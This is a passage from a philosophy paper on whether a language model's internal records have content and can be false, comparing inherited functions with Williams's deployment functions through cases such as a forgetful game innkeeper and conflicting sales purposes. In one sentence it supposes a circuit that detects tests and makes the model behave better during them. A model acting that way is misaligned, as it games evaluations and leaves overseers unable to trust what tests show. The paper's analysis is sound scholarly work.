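If a company deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions, answering them is the chatbot's function, even if its developers trained it only to predict text. The second definition is meant to answer Hurshman, who argues that engineers can't give functions to parts of a network they know nothing about. Williams compares these parts to minerals in Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater. Some of the minerals form plate-like structures that resist cracking. The Romans couldn't have known this, but they wanted concrete that lasted, and Williams argues that the minerals therefore had the function of forming these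 structures.

Unlike Cummins's account, this one provides a standard, because the people who deploy a system want it to behave a certain way. Williams also thinks it fits interpretability research better than a historical account does. Researchers usually want to predict failures and make models more useful, so they judge a model by the tasks people now use it for, regardless of what its training favoured.

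This describes much of the research well, but not all of it. Olsson and colleagues followed induction heads through training, and Rofin and colleagues used the training signal to explain why Othello models record squares that don't matter yet. Researchers also look for parts of a model that do things nobody wants. Suppose training accidentally produces a circuit that detects tests and makes the model behave better during them. If this doesn't help with anything people use the model for, the circuit has no deployment function, but it may well have a function from training.

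The accidental network's records have no content until someone puts the network to use. If a company found the file and deployed it to answer questions, its tagging components would immediately acquire functions, and customers could complain about its mistakes as they could about any other model's.

### New states again

Minerals of the same kind occur in every batch of Roman concrete, but Bob's record occurs only once. Nobody deployed the model to record where Bob lives. If his tag is wrong, the record doesn't contribute to answering the question correctly, so on a literal reading of the second definition it has no function to fail at. Williams writes that a component malfunctions when it fails to make its characteristic contribution, but a state that has never existed before has no characteristic contribution.

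Deployment functions therefore need a relational form, which Millikan's method supplies. People deploy the model to give the right answer to whatever they ask. The tagging components contribute by giving each person a tag that matches the tag of that person's city, and Bob's record inherits its function from these components in the usual way. The components' own function doesn't have to come from selection, so someone who rejects Millikan's historical account of where functions begin can still use her account of how new items inherit them.

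The choice between the two sources affects the range of admissible adaptors. Users want the right answer about everybody, including a woman named Paris who lives in Florence. If the tagging components have only ever worked for more typical names, Millikan's account may put this woman outside their range. On Williams's account, the system has clearly failed its user, but it is less clear that the components have failed, since they may never have been able to contribute in such cases.

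### The forgetful innkeeper

Suppose a game studio wants a forgetful innkeeper who mixes up his guests, and it picks a small model for the role because the model's tags are often wrong. When the model wrongly gives Bob the tag that matches Paris, the innkeeper forwards Bob's letters to Paris, which amuses the players. On Millikan's account, the record is still false. On Williams's account, the wrong tag seems to have performed its function, because it contributed to what the studio wanted.

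But the joke depends on the innkeeper being wrong about Bob, and the studio's purpose doesn't explain what makes him wrong. Williams could reply that only the innkeeper's words have to be false, which they are by the ordinary standards of English. That reply would use Grindrod's account to explain the error, and would leave open whether the state behind the words is false too.

The table gives each account's verdict when the model wrongly matches Bob with Paris.

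| Account | Trained model answering questions | Accidental network that nobody has deployed | Forgetful innkeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited functions | The record is false | The record has no content | The record is false |
| Deployment functions | The record is false | The record has no content yet | The record may have done its job |
| Present roles | False if we judge by what the tags usually do | The same | Depends on which capacity we want to explain |
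| Structural correspondence | False, given the task | No task, so no content | Depends on what sets the task |
| Public language | The answer is false, but the record has no content | The answer may be false, because it copies a word from the prompt | The answer is false, but the record has no content |

In the ordinary case, training and use favour the same thing, so the record can count as false on every account that gives it content. This may be why interpretability researchers rarely have to choose between the accounts.

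### When purposes conflict

Purposes can also conflict within one conversation. Suppose a travel company deploys a model to sell trips to Paris, and a customer who wants to visit Bob uses it to find out where he lives. On Williams's first definition, the model has both functions. If a wrong tag leads it to answer "Paris", the record doesn't help the customer find Bob, but it may well help the company sell a trip. Williams's abstract doesn't discuss such conflicts.

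We could say the record is false relative to the customer's purpose and not relative to the company's. This works well enough when the purposes belong to separate conversations, but here it would leave no plain answer to whether the model got Bob's city wrong. We could instead give one party's purpose priority. But if the company's comes first, a misleading sales pitch involves no error, and if the customer's comes first, a safety filter malfunctions whenever it blocks a request for dangerous instructions.

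It seems better to ask which purpose the tags characteristically serve. They help answer questions in almost every conversation and help sell trips to Paris only by accident, so the record is false. This gives the right verdict, but it relies on what the tags have done in many earlier conversations. Deployment functions may therefore need a history after all, though one of use rather than training.
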